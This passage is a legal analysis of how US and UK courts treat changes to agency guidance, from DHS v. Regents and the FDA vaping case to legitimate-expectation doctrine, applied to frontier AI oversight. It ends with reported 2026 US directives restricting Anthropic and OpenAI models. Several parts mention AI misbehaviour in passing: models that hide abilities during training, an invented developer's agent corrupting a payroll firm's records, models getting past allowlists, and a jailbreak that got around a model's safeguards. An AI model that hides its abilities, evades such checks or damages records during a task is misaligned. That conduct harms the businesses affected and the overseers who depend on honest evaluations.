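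Most living guidance will carry a warning that it creates no rights and may change. Under *DHS v. Regents* (2020), an agency may still have to consider people's reliance on a policy that carried such a warning. A 2012 memorandum had let people brought to the United States illegally as children apply for protection from deportation, two years at a time. About 700,000 people had that protection when the government ended the programme in 2017. The government argued that they could not rely on a temporary policy that said it gave them no rights. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the warnings might make their reliance weaker, but that officials had to weigh it before ending the policy. They could have considered, for instance, giving more time to people in the middle of a degree or medical treatment.

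A firm that wins on this ground usually gets a new decision, in which the agency can reach the same result with better reasons. But unlike fair notice, the duty to explain is also available to the people a policy protects. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), insurers successfully challenged the government's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. Osier, the payroll company that Tarn's agent harmed, could make the same complaint if an agency dropped a binding gateway requirement without explanation.

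### "You promised"

Between private parties, estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person reasonably relied on, but it rarely works against the federal government. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They told him the limit that had applied before Congress changed the law in 1982 and gave him an outdated form with the same limit. He took extra work and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to restore it because the Constitution lets the Treasury pay out money only as Congress has directed.

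That reasoning covers claims for public money. The Court left open whether estoppel could succeed in other cases, but noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government it had reviewed. An official who could bind the government by mistake could in effect rewrite a statute. The Court also feared that agencies would give less advice if they had to stand behind all of it. This is a serious concern for guidance, since an agency that could never withdraw a published version would publish less or say nothing definite. But the rule leaves a person like Richmond to bear the loss from the government's mistake. English courts protect reliance on published policies more strongly.

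An agency must follow its own binding procedures. In *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), regulations left it to the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide whether to suspend a deportation. Joseph Accardi alleged that the Attorney General had circulated a list of "unsavory characters" he wanted deported, that Accardi was on it, and that the Board had followed it. The Supreme Court held that Accardi was entitled to a new hearing if this was true, because the Attorney General had to follow the regulations unless he amended them.

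Courts have been less consistent about informal manuals. In *Morton v. Ruiz* (1974), the Supreme Court faulted the Bureau of Indian Affairs for ignoring a publication requirement in its own manual. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), it held that a Social Security claims manual had no legal force and did not bind the agency. If an agency promised in guidance to consult before each revision, a developer could not safely rely on that promise, but it could probably enforce the same promise in a regulation.

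### The e-cigarette makers

Developers may come to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release, on guidance that keeps changing. The closest precedent is the Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025). Two small companies, Triton and Vapetasia, made flavored liquids for refillable e-cigarettes. They applied for FDA approval on 9 September 2020, the court-ordered deadline. By then the FDA had spent two years describing what a good application might contain, in public meetings, guidance documents and a proposed rule. The agency denied both applications in 2021.

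| Subject | What the FDA said before the deadline | What it did in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | It would require "no specific studies"; literature reviews were acceptable but "less robust" | It wanted a randomised trial, a study following users over time, or other equally reliable evidence |
| Comparisons | Applicants could choose comparison products if they explained the choice | It wanted sweet flavours compared with tobacco flavour |
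| Device type | It would act first against flavoured cartridges, though it listed other priorities too | It refused sweet flavours for refillable devices as well |
| Marketing plans | They were "critical" to its review | It did not evaluate them, "for the sake of efficiency" |

The FDA's internal position had been less settled than its refusals suggested. In a memo of 9 July 2021, it called the lack of a trial or a long-term study a "fatal flaw". In a second memo, on 17 August, it allowed other strong evidence. It withdrew the second memo eight days later and then began refusing applications. It adopted its final rule on what applications must contain in October, after the refusals.

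In *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2024), the full Fifth Circuit ruled for the companies by ten votes to six. The majority held that the FDA had given no fair notice of the evidence it wanted, had changed its position without admitting it, and had then blamed applicants for relying on its guidance in good faith. The court called this a "surprise switcheroo", a phrase repeated in the title of The Volokh Conspiracy's *En Banc Fifth Circuit Rejects FDA's Vaping Regulation "Surprise Switcheroo"*. inversecondemnation's *CA5 government should not send you on a wild goose chase* (2024) quotes the majority's complaint that the FDA had declared its own instructions "all for naught".

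The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision. Justice Alito treated most of the companies' grievances as a claim that the FDA had changed its position, and found no change on studies, comparisons or device type. On studies, the FDA had never committed to a minimum. It had said that applicants without a trial would need other rigorous evidence, and the companies' evidence was weak. Their literature review found too little evidence to say whether flavours help people quit smoking. Vapetasia also submitted a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit, but the FDA found it was not tied closely enough to Vapetasia's own products.

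Alito conceded that the FDA had never spelled out the comparison it later required. He called the requirement a "natural consequence" of what the agency had said about flavours and young people, and noted that the companies' own applications contained such comparisons. On device type, the FDA's list of enforcement priorities was not a promise to leave everyone else alone. Even if it had been, the FDA had good reason to change course, because teenagers had moved from flavoured cartridges to flavoured disposables. The companies' hopes about enforcement also did not amount to serious reliance. The Court's earlier cases had set a "much higher bar", such as the decades of reliance in *Encino*.

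The marketing plans were the exception. The FDA no longer disputed that it was wrong to ignore them, but said the error was harmless because it had since read similar plans from other companies and refused those too. The justices told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether the error was harmless, using a test less demanding of the FDA than its first one.

Alito's reading of the documents is fair, but it gives agencies a reason to be vague. He described an agency "unable or unwilling" to say clearly what applicants had to provide, and this was largely why the companies lost. The FDA's position was weak only on marketing plans, where it had said something definite. Justice Sotomayor thought the agency had reasonably left applicants some flexibility. An official who reads the decision carefully will write "may" and "generally" wherever possible. The best defense of Alito's reading is that the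 FDA did not have to issue guidance at all, and might have issued less if courts had turned its hints into commitments. Still, companies had to prepare more than six million product applications from those hints, and an applicant cannot add a long-term study in the last month.

The justices assumed, without deciding, that the duty to explain a change applies to nonbinding guidance, because neither side disputed it. They noted that they had usually applied the duty to positions an agency had taken more formally, and that the memorandum in *Regents* had set up something close to a system of individual decisions. *Encino* gives firms some support on this point, since the Labor Department had set out its old position in that case in a letter and a handbook. The justices also did not decide whether the lack of clear notice violated due process.

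Hall, in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, thinks the answer to firms that protest against changes "midstream" is now clearer, and it is, at least for sweet flavours. In June 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel relied on *Wages* to hold that the FDA's comparison standard was "a balancing test, not a ban", according to the FDA Law Blog. Even the panel that ruled against the FDA in *NicQuid* two months later agreed that *Wages* ruled out the argument about a change of position. The Fifth Circuit did not decide a stronger claim about menthol. The FDA had said it would consider menthol products separately because they raised "unique considerations", but in internal memos of October 2022 it applied the same standard to them as to fruit and candy products.

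### A change halfway through training

In this invented example, Congress has required an agency to approve each frontier model as "acceptably safe" before release. Version 4 of the agency's guidance says that a safety case may rest on tests of the finished model. Tarn, an AI firm, starts a nine-month training run. Five months later, the agency issues version 5, in which it asks for tests on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. It has learned that some models begin to hide abilities partway through training. Tarn has kept no early checkpoints and cannot recreate them without starting again. It finishes the run, and the agency refuses approval.

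Tarn could defeat a fine for failing to keep checkpoints before version 5, because no one had told it to. It would have more difficulty using that argument against the refusal of its application. The D.C. Circuit has applied fair notice to rejected applications, in a 1987 case about companies that filed radio licence applications at the wrong office under unclear FCC rules. But Tarn knew about the new request four months before it applied, and the agency would say that it was judging the model's safety, not punishing Tarn for its record-keeping.

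Whether Tarn could show a change of position would depend on the wording of version 4. If the agency wrote that tests of the finished model "may be sufficient", Tarn would be in much the same situation as Triton and Vapetasia. If it wrote that they "are sufficient", version 5 would be a change, and the agency would have to acknowledge it and give good reasons. The discovery about hidden abilities is a good reason to want checkpoints, but it does not explain why the agency refused to consider a substitute from a developer that could no longer supply them. Tarn's best argument would be that the agency never considered runs already under way.

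Tarn's reliance would seem weak compared with the decades of reliance in *Encino*, even if the run cost $400 million, because Tarn relied for five months on a document that the agency had promised to revise. A judge who took *Regents* seriously would still expect the agency to have considered that reliance. If Tarn won, the agency would have to decide again, perhaps after looking at other evidence. The court would not order the agency to approve the model, and no version of the guidance could stop the agency from refusing an unsafe model.

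No agency can enforce the October 2026 practices, so NIST, NSA and CISA could replace Ver 1.0 at any time without owing Tarn a transition period or even an explanation.

### Dated versions and transition periods

Agencies can give firms more certainty than courts require. The easiest way is to date every version, keep the old ones online, and mark them as superseded. Richmond would have been better off if the Navy's form had carried an expiry date. These steps barely reduce safety, provided that nobody mistakes an archived version for current advice.

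Transition periods carry more risk. When the FDA brought e-cigarettes under its approval system in 2016, selling them without approval became illegal, but the agency held off enforcement for two to three years so that companies could apply. It later tried to use guidance to extend the period to 2022. The American Academy of Pediatrics sued, and a federal court imposed an earlier deadline. The Supreme Court cited estimates of about 3 million school-age users in the mid-2010s and about 3.6 million later. According to the Fifth Circuit, the FDA found that use had fallen since 2019 as enforcement increased, to at most 2.55 million users in 2022. These figures do not prove that the delay caused the increase, but they show that school-age users bear the risk while companies adjust.

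The same delay would be far too long for AI. At the recent pace of releases, even a six-month transition could cover two to six new models from one developer. If the agency learned that new models can get past allowlists, a developer allowed to keep relying on one for six months would put companies like Osier at risk to save itself the cost of a gateway.

An agency could reduce that cost by treating safeguards and evidence differently. When there is evidence of serious danger, a safeguard that a developer can install within days, such as a gateway, could apply almost at once. A request for evidence that a developer must collect from the start of training could apply only to runs that begin after the version's date. Tarn could submit more intensive tests of its finished model in place of the missing checkpoints. The agency would know less about that model than about later ones, so it would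 need to keep the power to insist on checkpoints where nothing else could reveal the danger, even though some developers would then lose a training run through no fault of their own.

Agencies can also promise not to penalise conduct that followed the version then in force. The promise does little harm to safety if it ends when the new version takes effect, because a fine cannot undo a past test. It becomes dangerous if it covers continuing conduct. If the FDA had promised in 2020 not to act against any vaping product except cartridges, it could not have responded when teenagers moved to disposables. The promise should also exclude a developer that knew of a danger the guidance had missed, or firms would have a reason to stop looking for dangers once they had met the current version. And it should not cover lawsuits by victims, since Osier's loss is the same whichever version Tarn followed.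 Congress can give firms stronger protection through a statutory safe harbour.

An agency should be able to shorten a transition in an emergency if it publishes its evidence and reviews the decision soon after. It would do best to put these terms, including the emergency exception, in a regulation made after notice and comment. The guidance could still change in weeks, but under *Accardi* the agency would have to follow its own rules for changing it. If the terms appeared only in the guidance, the agency could revise them along with the rest of it.

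## When a UK public body must keep to its published policy

British courts sometimes make a public body keep its promises, which American courts almost never do. Under the doctrine of legitimate expectation, if a public body has made a clear promise or followed a settled practice, a court can require it to keep to that promise or practice unless it can justify a change. Charles Richmond, the Navy welder who lost six months of his pension, would probably have lost in Britain too, because a statute set the earnings limit and British courts don't make officials break a statute to keep a promise. The doctrine helps people when the law leaves the public body a choice, as it usually does for bodies that issue guidance.

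### Expecting a hearing

The early cases were about procedure. In 1980, after Hong Kong's colonial government toughened its policy on illegal immigrants, an official announced that it would interview those from Macau and decide each case on its merits. Ng Yuen Shiu, who had entered illegally from Macau, came forward. Officials let him answer their questions but not explain why he should stay, and ordered his removal. In *Attorney General of Hong Kong v Ng Yuen Shiu* (1983), the Privy Council, which heard appeals from British colonies, quashed the order because the government had not kept its promise. The government could still remove him after a fair hearing.

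In the GCHQ case (1985), the claimants relied on a past practice instead of a promise. Margaret Thatcher's government had barred staff at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from belonging to national trade unions, and had not consulted the unions first. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that the unions could normally have expected consultation, because the government had consulted them about important changes since 1947. The unions still lost, because ministers feared that consultation would set off the strikes they were trying to prevent, and the judges accepted that national security came first.

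Lawyers call an expectation of this kind procedural. Meeting it takes a government some time, but after listening the government can still do what it had planned. A substantive expectation is of the promised thing itself, such as a tax treatment or a place to live. A court that enforces one stops the government from doing what it now thinks best.

Either way, the claimant has to prove that the public body committed itself. In the *MFK Underwriting* case (1990), Lloyd's underwriting agents had asked the Inland Revenue how it would tax the gains on certain index-linked bonds, and complained when it later taxed them as income. Lord Justice Bingham said that taxpayers could rely on such an answer only if they had disclosed everything relevant when asking and the answer was "clear, unambiguous and devoid of relevant qualification". The agents lost. Most living guidance would fail this test, since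 officials qualify it with "may" and "where possible" and usually say they will revise it.

### A home for life

Pamela Coughlan was severely disabled after a road accident. In 1993 her health authority wanted to close the hospital where she lived, so it moved her and seven other patients to a new unit, Mardon House, and assured them it would be their "home for life". Five years later the authority decided to close Mardon House as well because it considered it too expensive.

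The Court of Appeal's judgment in *Coughlan* (2001) is still the leading one on substantive expectations. The UK Supreme Court has since quoted its account of what a judge should do in three situations:

- If the public body only had to bear its earlier policy in mind, the judge asks whether the new decision is irrational, meaning one that no reasonable body could have made.
- If the body promised to consult, the judge makes it consult unless there is an overriding reason not to, and decides whether the reason is good enough.
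- If the body promised a substantive benefit, the judge weighs fairness against the public interest in the change, and decides whether breaking the promise would be so unfair as to be an abuse of power.

The judges put Coughlan's case under the last heading because the promise mattered greatly to her, only a few people had received it, and keeping it would cost the authority only money. The authority had also not offered her an equivalent home. The decision to close Mardon House was unlawful because, according to the Legal Action Group's *R v North and East Devon Health Authority ex p Coughlan*, the authority had neither taken full account of the promise nor shown that a public interest overrode it.

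### How later judges limited the doctrine

The test of whether a decision is "so unfair as to be an abuse of power" gives judges little guidance. In *Nadarajah* (2005), an asylum case, Lord Justice Laws tried to make it more exact. He thought a public body should be able to break its promise only if the law requires it to, or if doing so is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate public aim. Breaking a promise is harder to justify if it was unambiguous, was made to a particular person or group, and they relied on it and were worse off for it. It is easier to justify on what he called "macro-political" questions, meaning broad national policy choices. His remarks weren't necessary to decide the case, so they didn't bind later courts, but judges have often used them.

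*Bhatt Murphy* (2008) concerned ordinary policies that nobody had promised to keep. Ministers had ended a discretionary scheme that compensated victims of miscarriages of justice, and had cut the legal fees it paid, without consulting anyone. The challengers lost. Lord Justice Laws thought the doctrine would expand far beyond its proper limits if it covered every long-standing policy. Lord Justice Sedley's account of what people can expect from a policy that may change is the closest British law comes to a rule for frequently updated guidance. He said the public body should apply the current policy fairly to their case, and if it changes the policy to their disadvantage, it should not unfairly defeat any legitimate reliance they have placed on it.

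A 2018 case tested whether a firm can claim the benefit of an assurance that a regulator gave to its competitor. The Office of Fair Trading had accused Gallaher, a tobacco manufacturer, and several retailers of fixing cigarette prices. Gallaher and the supermarket chain Somerfield settled in return for lower penalties. Another retailer, TM Retail, also settled, but only after an official told it that it would benefit if another company appealed and won. Nobody told Gallaher or Somerfield about this assurance. Six companies then won their appeals, and the regulator repaid TM Retail's penalty of £2,668,991 but refused to repay Gallaher and Somerfield.

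Lord Carnwath (2018), in *R v The Competition and Markets Authority*, upheld the refusal. Neither unequal treatment nor an unfair result is by itself a ground for judicial review in Britain. A claimant must show something more, such as irrationality or a broken legitimate expectation. The regulator had a rational reason to treat TM Retail differently, because TM Retail had relied on an official's assurance, even though the official should never have given it. Carnwath accepted that Gallaher and Somerfield could have expected equal treatment during the negotiations, since the regulator had told the parties it would treat them equally, but this did not entitle them to a refund four years later.

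A regulator that privately answers a developer's questions about its guidance can therefore become bound to that developer alone. Publishing the answers would let other developers rely on them or object to them.

The hardest case is *Finucane* (2019). Loyalist gunmen murdered Patrick Finucane, a Belfast solicitor, in February 1989, and later investigations found that state agents were involved. In 2002 the government appointed Peter Cory, a retired Canadian judge, to examine this and other killings, and promised a public inquiry into any death for which he recommended one. He recommended one for Finucane in 2004. The government that took office in 2010 instead chose a quicker review of the documents, without oral hearings. Shortly before that decision, the senior civil servant Jeremy Heywood had written that he could not "really think of any argument to defend not having a proper inquiry".

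The UK Supreme Court agreed with Finucane's widow that the promise was unequivocal. Lord Kerr said that a public body may depart from such a promise only if it shows that doing so is fair, and that the court decides what is fair. But he held that it will be difficult to hold ministers to their word when political circumstances change and they decide in good faith, on genuine policy grounds, to do something else. Finucane's widow lost on this point, but according to the court's summary, she won a declaration that the state had not investigated the killing as human rights law requires.

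A technical document marked "Ver 1.0" is unlikely to bind ministers if a promise that clear could not. The judgment was more helpful to claimants on reliance. Kerr would not have required them to prove that relying on the promise had harmed them, because officials could then break promises at whim to anyone who couldn't show a loss. Public Law for Everyone's *The Supreme Court’s judgment in Finucane* (2019) notes that Carnwath was inclined to agree. Neither judge had to decide the point. A developer that has spent money in reliance on the old policy will still have a stronger argument than one that hasn't.

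### Whether courts should enforce substantive expectations at all

British judges have not always accepted that they should weigh the fairness of a change in policy. The Court of Appeal called that idea "heresy" in *Hargreaves* (1997) but later adopted it in *Coughlan*. Courts in Canada and Australia still decline to enforce substantive expectations.

The academic case for enforcing legitimate expectations goes back to a 1988 article by Christopher Forsyth. Young, in *Stuck at a Crossroad*, explains that Forsyth traced the doctrine to a German principle that protects people's trust in the administration. Protecting that trust promotes legal certainty, but courts must ensure that it does not restrict officials' discretion too much.

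Critics think courts already hold public bodies too strictly to their policies. Voters elect governments partly to change policies, and a judge who hears from one claimant may not see who loses out if the promise is kept. In *Coughlan* that was presumably other patients in Devon. Officials might also publish less if courts enforced what they published, as the US Supreme Court feared in Richmond's case. Supporters can answer that the government may still break a promise for a good enough reason, and that without the doctrine, whoever trusted the promise bears the whole loss when the policy changes.

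The doctrine's purpose affects who can use it. Laws and Kerr based it on good administration, by which they meant that public bodies should deal straightforwardly with the public. Public Law for Everyone doubts that this is a separate value and suggests legal certainty as a better foundation. A doctrine based on certainty would mainly protect firms that plan around a policy, such as Tarn, the invented developer. Good administration is broad enough to cover Osier too, the payroll company whose records Tarn's agent corrupted. Osier made no plans around anyone's advice on testing agents, but it would have been better off if regulators had done what they said they would.

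The argument for giving frontier AI developers strong substantive protection seems weak. There are only a few of them, so a promise to them might resemble the promise to eight patients. But keeping a promise about safety can do other people much worse harm than financial loss. Developers also have lawyers and have usually been warned that the guidance will change. They have a better claim to procedural protection, which would mean being heard before a revision and having regulators consider the work they have already begun.

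### The version in force

In *Hargreaves*, prisoners had signed documents telling them when they could apply for home leave. The Home Secretary then changed the policy so that they had to serve half their sentence first instead of a third. The court held that the prisoners could expect only to be considered under whatever policy was in force when officials decided their applications. In *Odelola* (2009), the House of Lords took much the same view of the Immigration Rules. A Nigerian doctor had applied to stay for postgraduate training, and the government changed the requirements while her application was pending. The Lords held that the government could refuse her under the new requirements.

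Tarn began its training run under version 4 of the invented safety-case guidance and finished it under version 5, so it would have trouble holding the regulator to version 4. It could use Sedley's remark about reliance to argue that the regulator should at least have considered runs already under way. The regulator would reply that it had numbered the versions to show that the guidance would change.

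Provisional guidance still binds the public body while it is in force. In *Mandalia* (2015), an Indian student applying to extend his stay had to show that he had held £5,400 for 28 days, but he sent bank statements covering only 22. Under an internal instruction, officials should have asked him for the missing evidence, but they refused his application without doing so. The UK Supreme Court held the refusal unlawful because officials must follow their policy unless they have a good reason not to. The student had not known about the instruction when he applied, so he could hardly have expected officials to follow it. The court said this did not matter because the duty is separate from legitimate expectation.

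*Mandalia* may matter more to developers than *Coughlan* does, because it requires neither a promise nor reliance and applies equally to a policy that is three weeks old.

A public body needs cogent reasons to depart from a statutory code that Parliament expects it to follow. Under the mental health code at issue in *Munjaz* (2005), a doctor should see a patient in seclusion every four hours. Ashworth, a high-security hospital, arranged fewer visits once a patient had been in seclusion for some days. By three votes to two, the House of Lords accepted its reasons, which were that the code was meant for psychiatric hospitals in general and did not deal with the long seclusion of unusually dangerous patients. Lord Bingham wrote that the code was much more than advice, though less than an instruction.

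A public body also can't publish one policy and apply another. From 2006 to 2008, the Home Office's published policy was a presumption in favour of releasing foreign prisoners who had finished their sentences and were awaiting deportation, but its officials followed an unpublished policy of detaining nearly all of them. In *Lumba* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that this made the detention of two men unlawful, but it awarded them only £1 each because the Home Office would have detained them under the published policy anyway. Lord Dyson said that public bodies need to publish only what people must know to argue their case before a decision is made. An AI regulator could probably keep its test questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them, as long as it published the standard it was applying.

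The duty to follow policy has to fit with an older rule that a body with discretion must not give it up by applying a policy mechanically. British Oxygen spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and asked the Board of Trade for an investment grant. The Board had a policy of refusing grants for items costing less than £25, and each cylinder cost about £20. In *British Oxygen* (1971), the House of Lords held that the Board could have a policy, even one so precise that it resembled a rule, as long as it was willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. The company lost because the Board had listened to it.

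Together, these cases impose a legal duty close to the "principled flexibility" that Parrillo recommends. A regulator whose guidance calls for a monitored gateway would normally have to accept a developer that had one, and would have to hear a developer that had found something better. It could still drop the advice next month if its evidence changed. British law does better than American law on the accountability test that requires consequences when a public body departs from its own text.

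### Guidance that gets the law wrong

British courts can review guidance before anyone applies it, without the American argument about whether it is final. They do so on narrow grounds. In *A v Home Secretary* (2021), a convicted sex offender challenged Home Office guidance to the police on when to warn a parent about someone who has contact with a child. He said the guidance should have made it clearer that the police ought to ask for the offender's side first. The UK Supreme Court rejected the challenge and explained when guidance is unlawful for misstating the law. The question is whether it tells people to do something unlawful, or approves of their doing it. This can happen in three ways:

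- It contains a statement of law that is wrong and would lead someone who followed it to break a legal duty.
- Its author had a duty to give accurate advice about the law, and misstated it or left something out.
- Its author had no such duty but claimed to give a full account of the law, and didn't.

A public body does not have to remove every risk that people will misapply its guidance. This suits living guidance, because officials can publish a short document on one new danger without covering every legal problem around it. But the test in *A* concerns only errors of law. If a British body advised developers that an allowlist was enough, and new models could get past allowlists, Osier could not use *A* to have the advice withdrawn. It would have to show that the advice was irrational, which is much harder.

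### What Britain's AI guidance promises

In a March 2023 white paper, the government set out five principles for AI, covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest decisions. The principles had no statutory force. Existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and finance, would apply them within their own powers, and ministers anticipated later adding a legal duty for those regulators to have due regard to them.

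Nobody could have enforced that plan, because "anticipate" is not a clear promise and courts are very reluctant to hold ministers to a promise of new legislation. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of the companies that develop the most powerful models. But the Court of Appeal held in *Begbie* (2000), a case about subsidised places at private schools, that promises made in opposition don't bind a party once it is in government.

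The principles also set out how regulators and firms should behave, while legitimate expectation depends on what a public body has said about its own conduct. The government's voluntary cyber security code for AI is likewise about how others should behave. When officials advise developers to secure their models, they are not saying how they will treat developers that do. A developer could rely on a statement such as "we will not take action against firms that follow this code", but only if the public body had some action it could take.

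Regulators with statutory powers are in a different position. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law and can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It has published guidance on how that law applies to AI, and the Data Protection Act 2018 also requires it to publish guidance on how it will use its enforcement powers. Courts could hold the ICO to the current version of that guidance under *Mandalia*. But the ICO's powers cover personal data, and much of what could go wrong with a frontier model doesn't involve personal data.

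No regulator is responsible specifically for frontier models. The AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is part of a government department and tests models with their developers' consent. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a committee of MPs, reviewed this arrangement in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the UK has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and that AISI "is not a regulator". Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident, or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. The MPs listed ten gaps, including no power to halt a deployment and no duty to report incidents.

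Ministers still want AISI to influence what developers do. In his 12 October speech as AI minister, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said AISI would have a significant role in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards. The same day, he advised developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Ignoring that advice would not in itself break the law.

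### The bill before Parliament

The government has begun to take some powers through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules for essential services and their digital suppliers. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported in September that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security, but had not decided how far to go. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described the government in October as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

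The government tabled an AI amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents it as a way to learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026) opposes the amendment in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. She says it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run tests and penalise those that refuse. A developer could be covered as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. She also objects that the government introduced the amendment at the last substantive stage for amendments, leaving Parliament little time to examine it.

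The bill was not yet law in early December. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. After it passes, many of its measures will still need secondary legislation, according to *Updating the UK's cyber security regulations* by the trade body ADS, which also expects a code of practice explaining the new rules. If the law tells regulators to have regard to that code, then, like Ashworth, they will need cogent reasons to depart from it.

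The bill would help Osier less. It would require digital service providers, managed service providers and data centres to notify customers probably harmed by an incident, but Osier was never Tarn's customer.

### Who could sue, and over what

A claimant in judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter and must normally act promptly, within three months at most. British judges interpret this test generously, and campaign groups often meet it. In 2007, for example, Greenpeace persuaded the High Court that the government had acted unlawfully in backing new nuclear power stations, because ministers had promised "the fullest public consultation" in a white paper and then run an inadequate one. A white paper can therefore create an enforceable expectation about procedure if its wording is definite enough.

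Finding a decision to challenge will usually be harder than finding a claimant. Suppose Tarn and Osier both operate in Britain, and the records Tarn's agent copied contained personal data of Osier's staff.

| Decision | Claimant | Best argument | Prospects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers replace the 2023 principles | A developer or campaign group | They should have consulted first | Poor without a clear promise to consult |
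| The ICO fines Tarn for something its current guidance accepts | Tarn | *Mandalia* | Good, though Tarn would normally appeal to a tribunal |
| The ICO takes no action over the copied records | Osier's staff | It ignored its own enforcement policy | Weak, unless the policy clearly called for action |
| Ministers use the proposed powers against Tarn under unpublished criteria | Tarn | *Lumba* | Good, unless national security justified the secrecy |
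| AISI chooses not to test Tarn's model | Tarn or a campaign group | It departed from its published policy on what to test | None, unless it has published one |

Osier's staff have a weak case because regulators have wide discretion over which complaints to pursue. In *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO need not reach a conclusion on the merits of every complaint. People harmed by an AI system can get a hearing in a British court more easily than in an American one, but the judge may still decide that the regulator was entitled not to pursue their complaint.

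A claimant who wins usually gets only a new decision, as in the United States. *Coughlan* is famous partly because the court made the health authority keep its promise.

AISI could make itself more accountable without waiting for Parliament by publishing a policy on how it chooses models to test, when it tells the public what it has found, and what it does when a developer disputes the result. Under *Mandalia*, it would probably have to follow the current version or give a good reason for departing from it, and under *Hargreaves* it could revise the policy as models changed. A developer could still refuse to let AISI test its model.

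## A voluntary framework backed by other powers

American developers, like British ones, can legally refuse to let their government test a model before release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 asks for their cooperation and sets no penalty for refusing. But ten days after he signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force two of Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI restricted its next model at the White House's request.

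American developers still don't legally need approval to release a model. If they now think they need it anyway, the order's requests have practical binding effect.

### What the order asks for

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June. He gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of what AI models can do in cyber security. A model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a designation the director of the NSA makes after consulting other officials.

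The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered and give the government up to 30 days' access. It can also help officials choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The government's 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than 30 days, which is a substantial delay at the recent pace of releases. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) mentions reports that the access period was 90 days until companies lobbied against it.

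Trump wrote that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorised a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer covers only that section, and elsewhere in the order he preserved every power that agencies already had by law, including export controls. He added that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

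The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in June that developers might not know beforehand whether a model would cross a classified threshold. It also thought voluntary terms could become expected practice once most of the industry accepted them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed to the opposite risk, that major developers would decline to take part and leave gaps in the review. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

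### The directive to Anthropic

In April Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations so that they could fix their own software. By June it was also offering Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, to the public.

On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff in the United States, from Fable 5 and the newer Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving a foreigner controlled technology inside the country as an export. Anthropic shut both models down for all customers to be sure of complying. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the framework's text, alleges in its *Complaint* (2026) that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

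Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. It said it had seen a demonstration in which the jailbreak found a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and outsiders can't easily check it because officials had described their evidence to the company only verbally.

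The government relaxed the directive in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the remaining restrictions, and Fable 5 was back on public sale the next day.

### The request to OpenAI

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cyber security and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release.

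OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it offered the model to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved each of them, but OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government about their participation. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

OpenAI was not happy about the preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that it was happening "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, but that it had agreed because it considered the preview "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". That explanation suggests OpenAI did not feel entirely free to release its own model. On 8 July Axios reported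 that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light", and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

### The framework and the records suit
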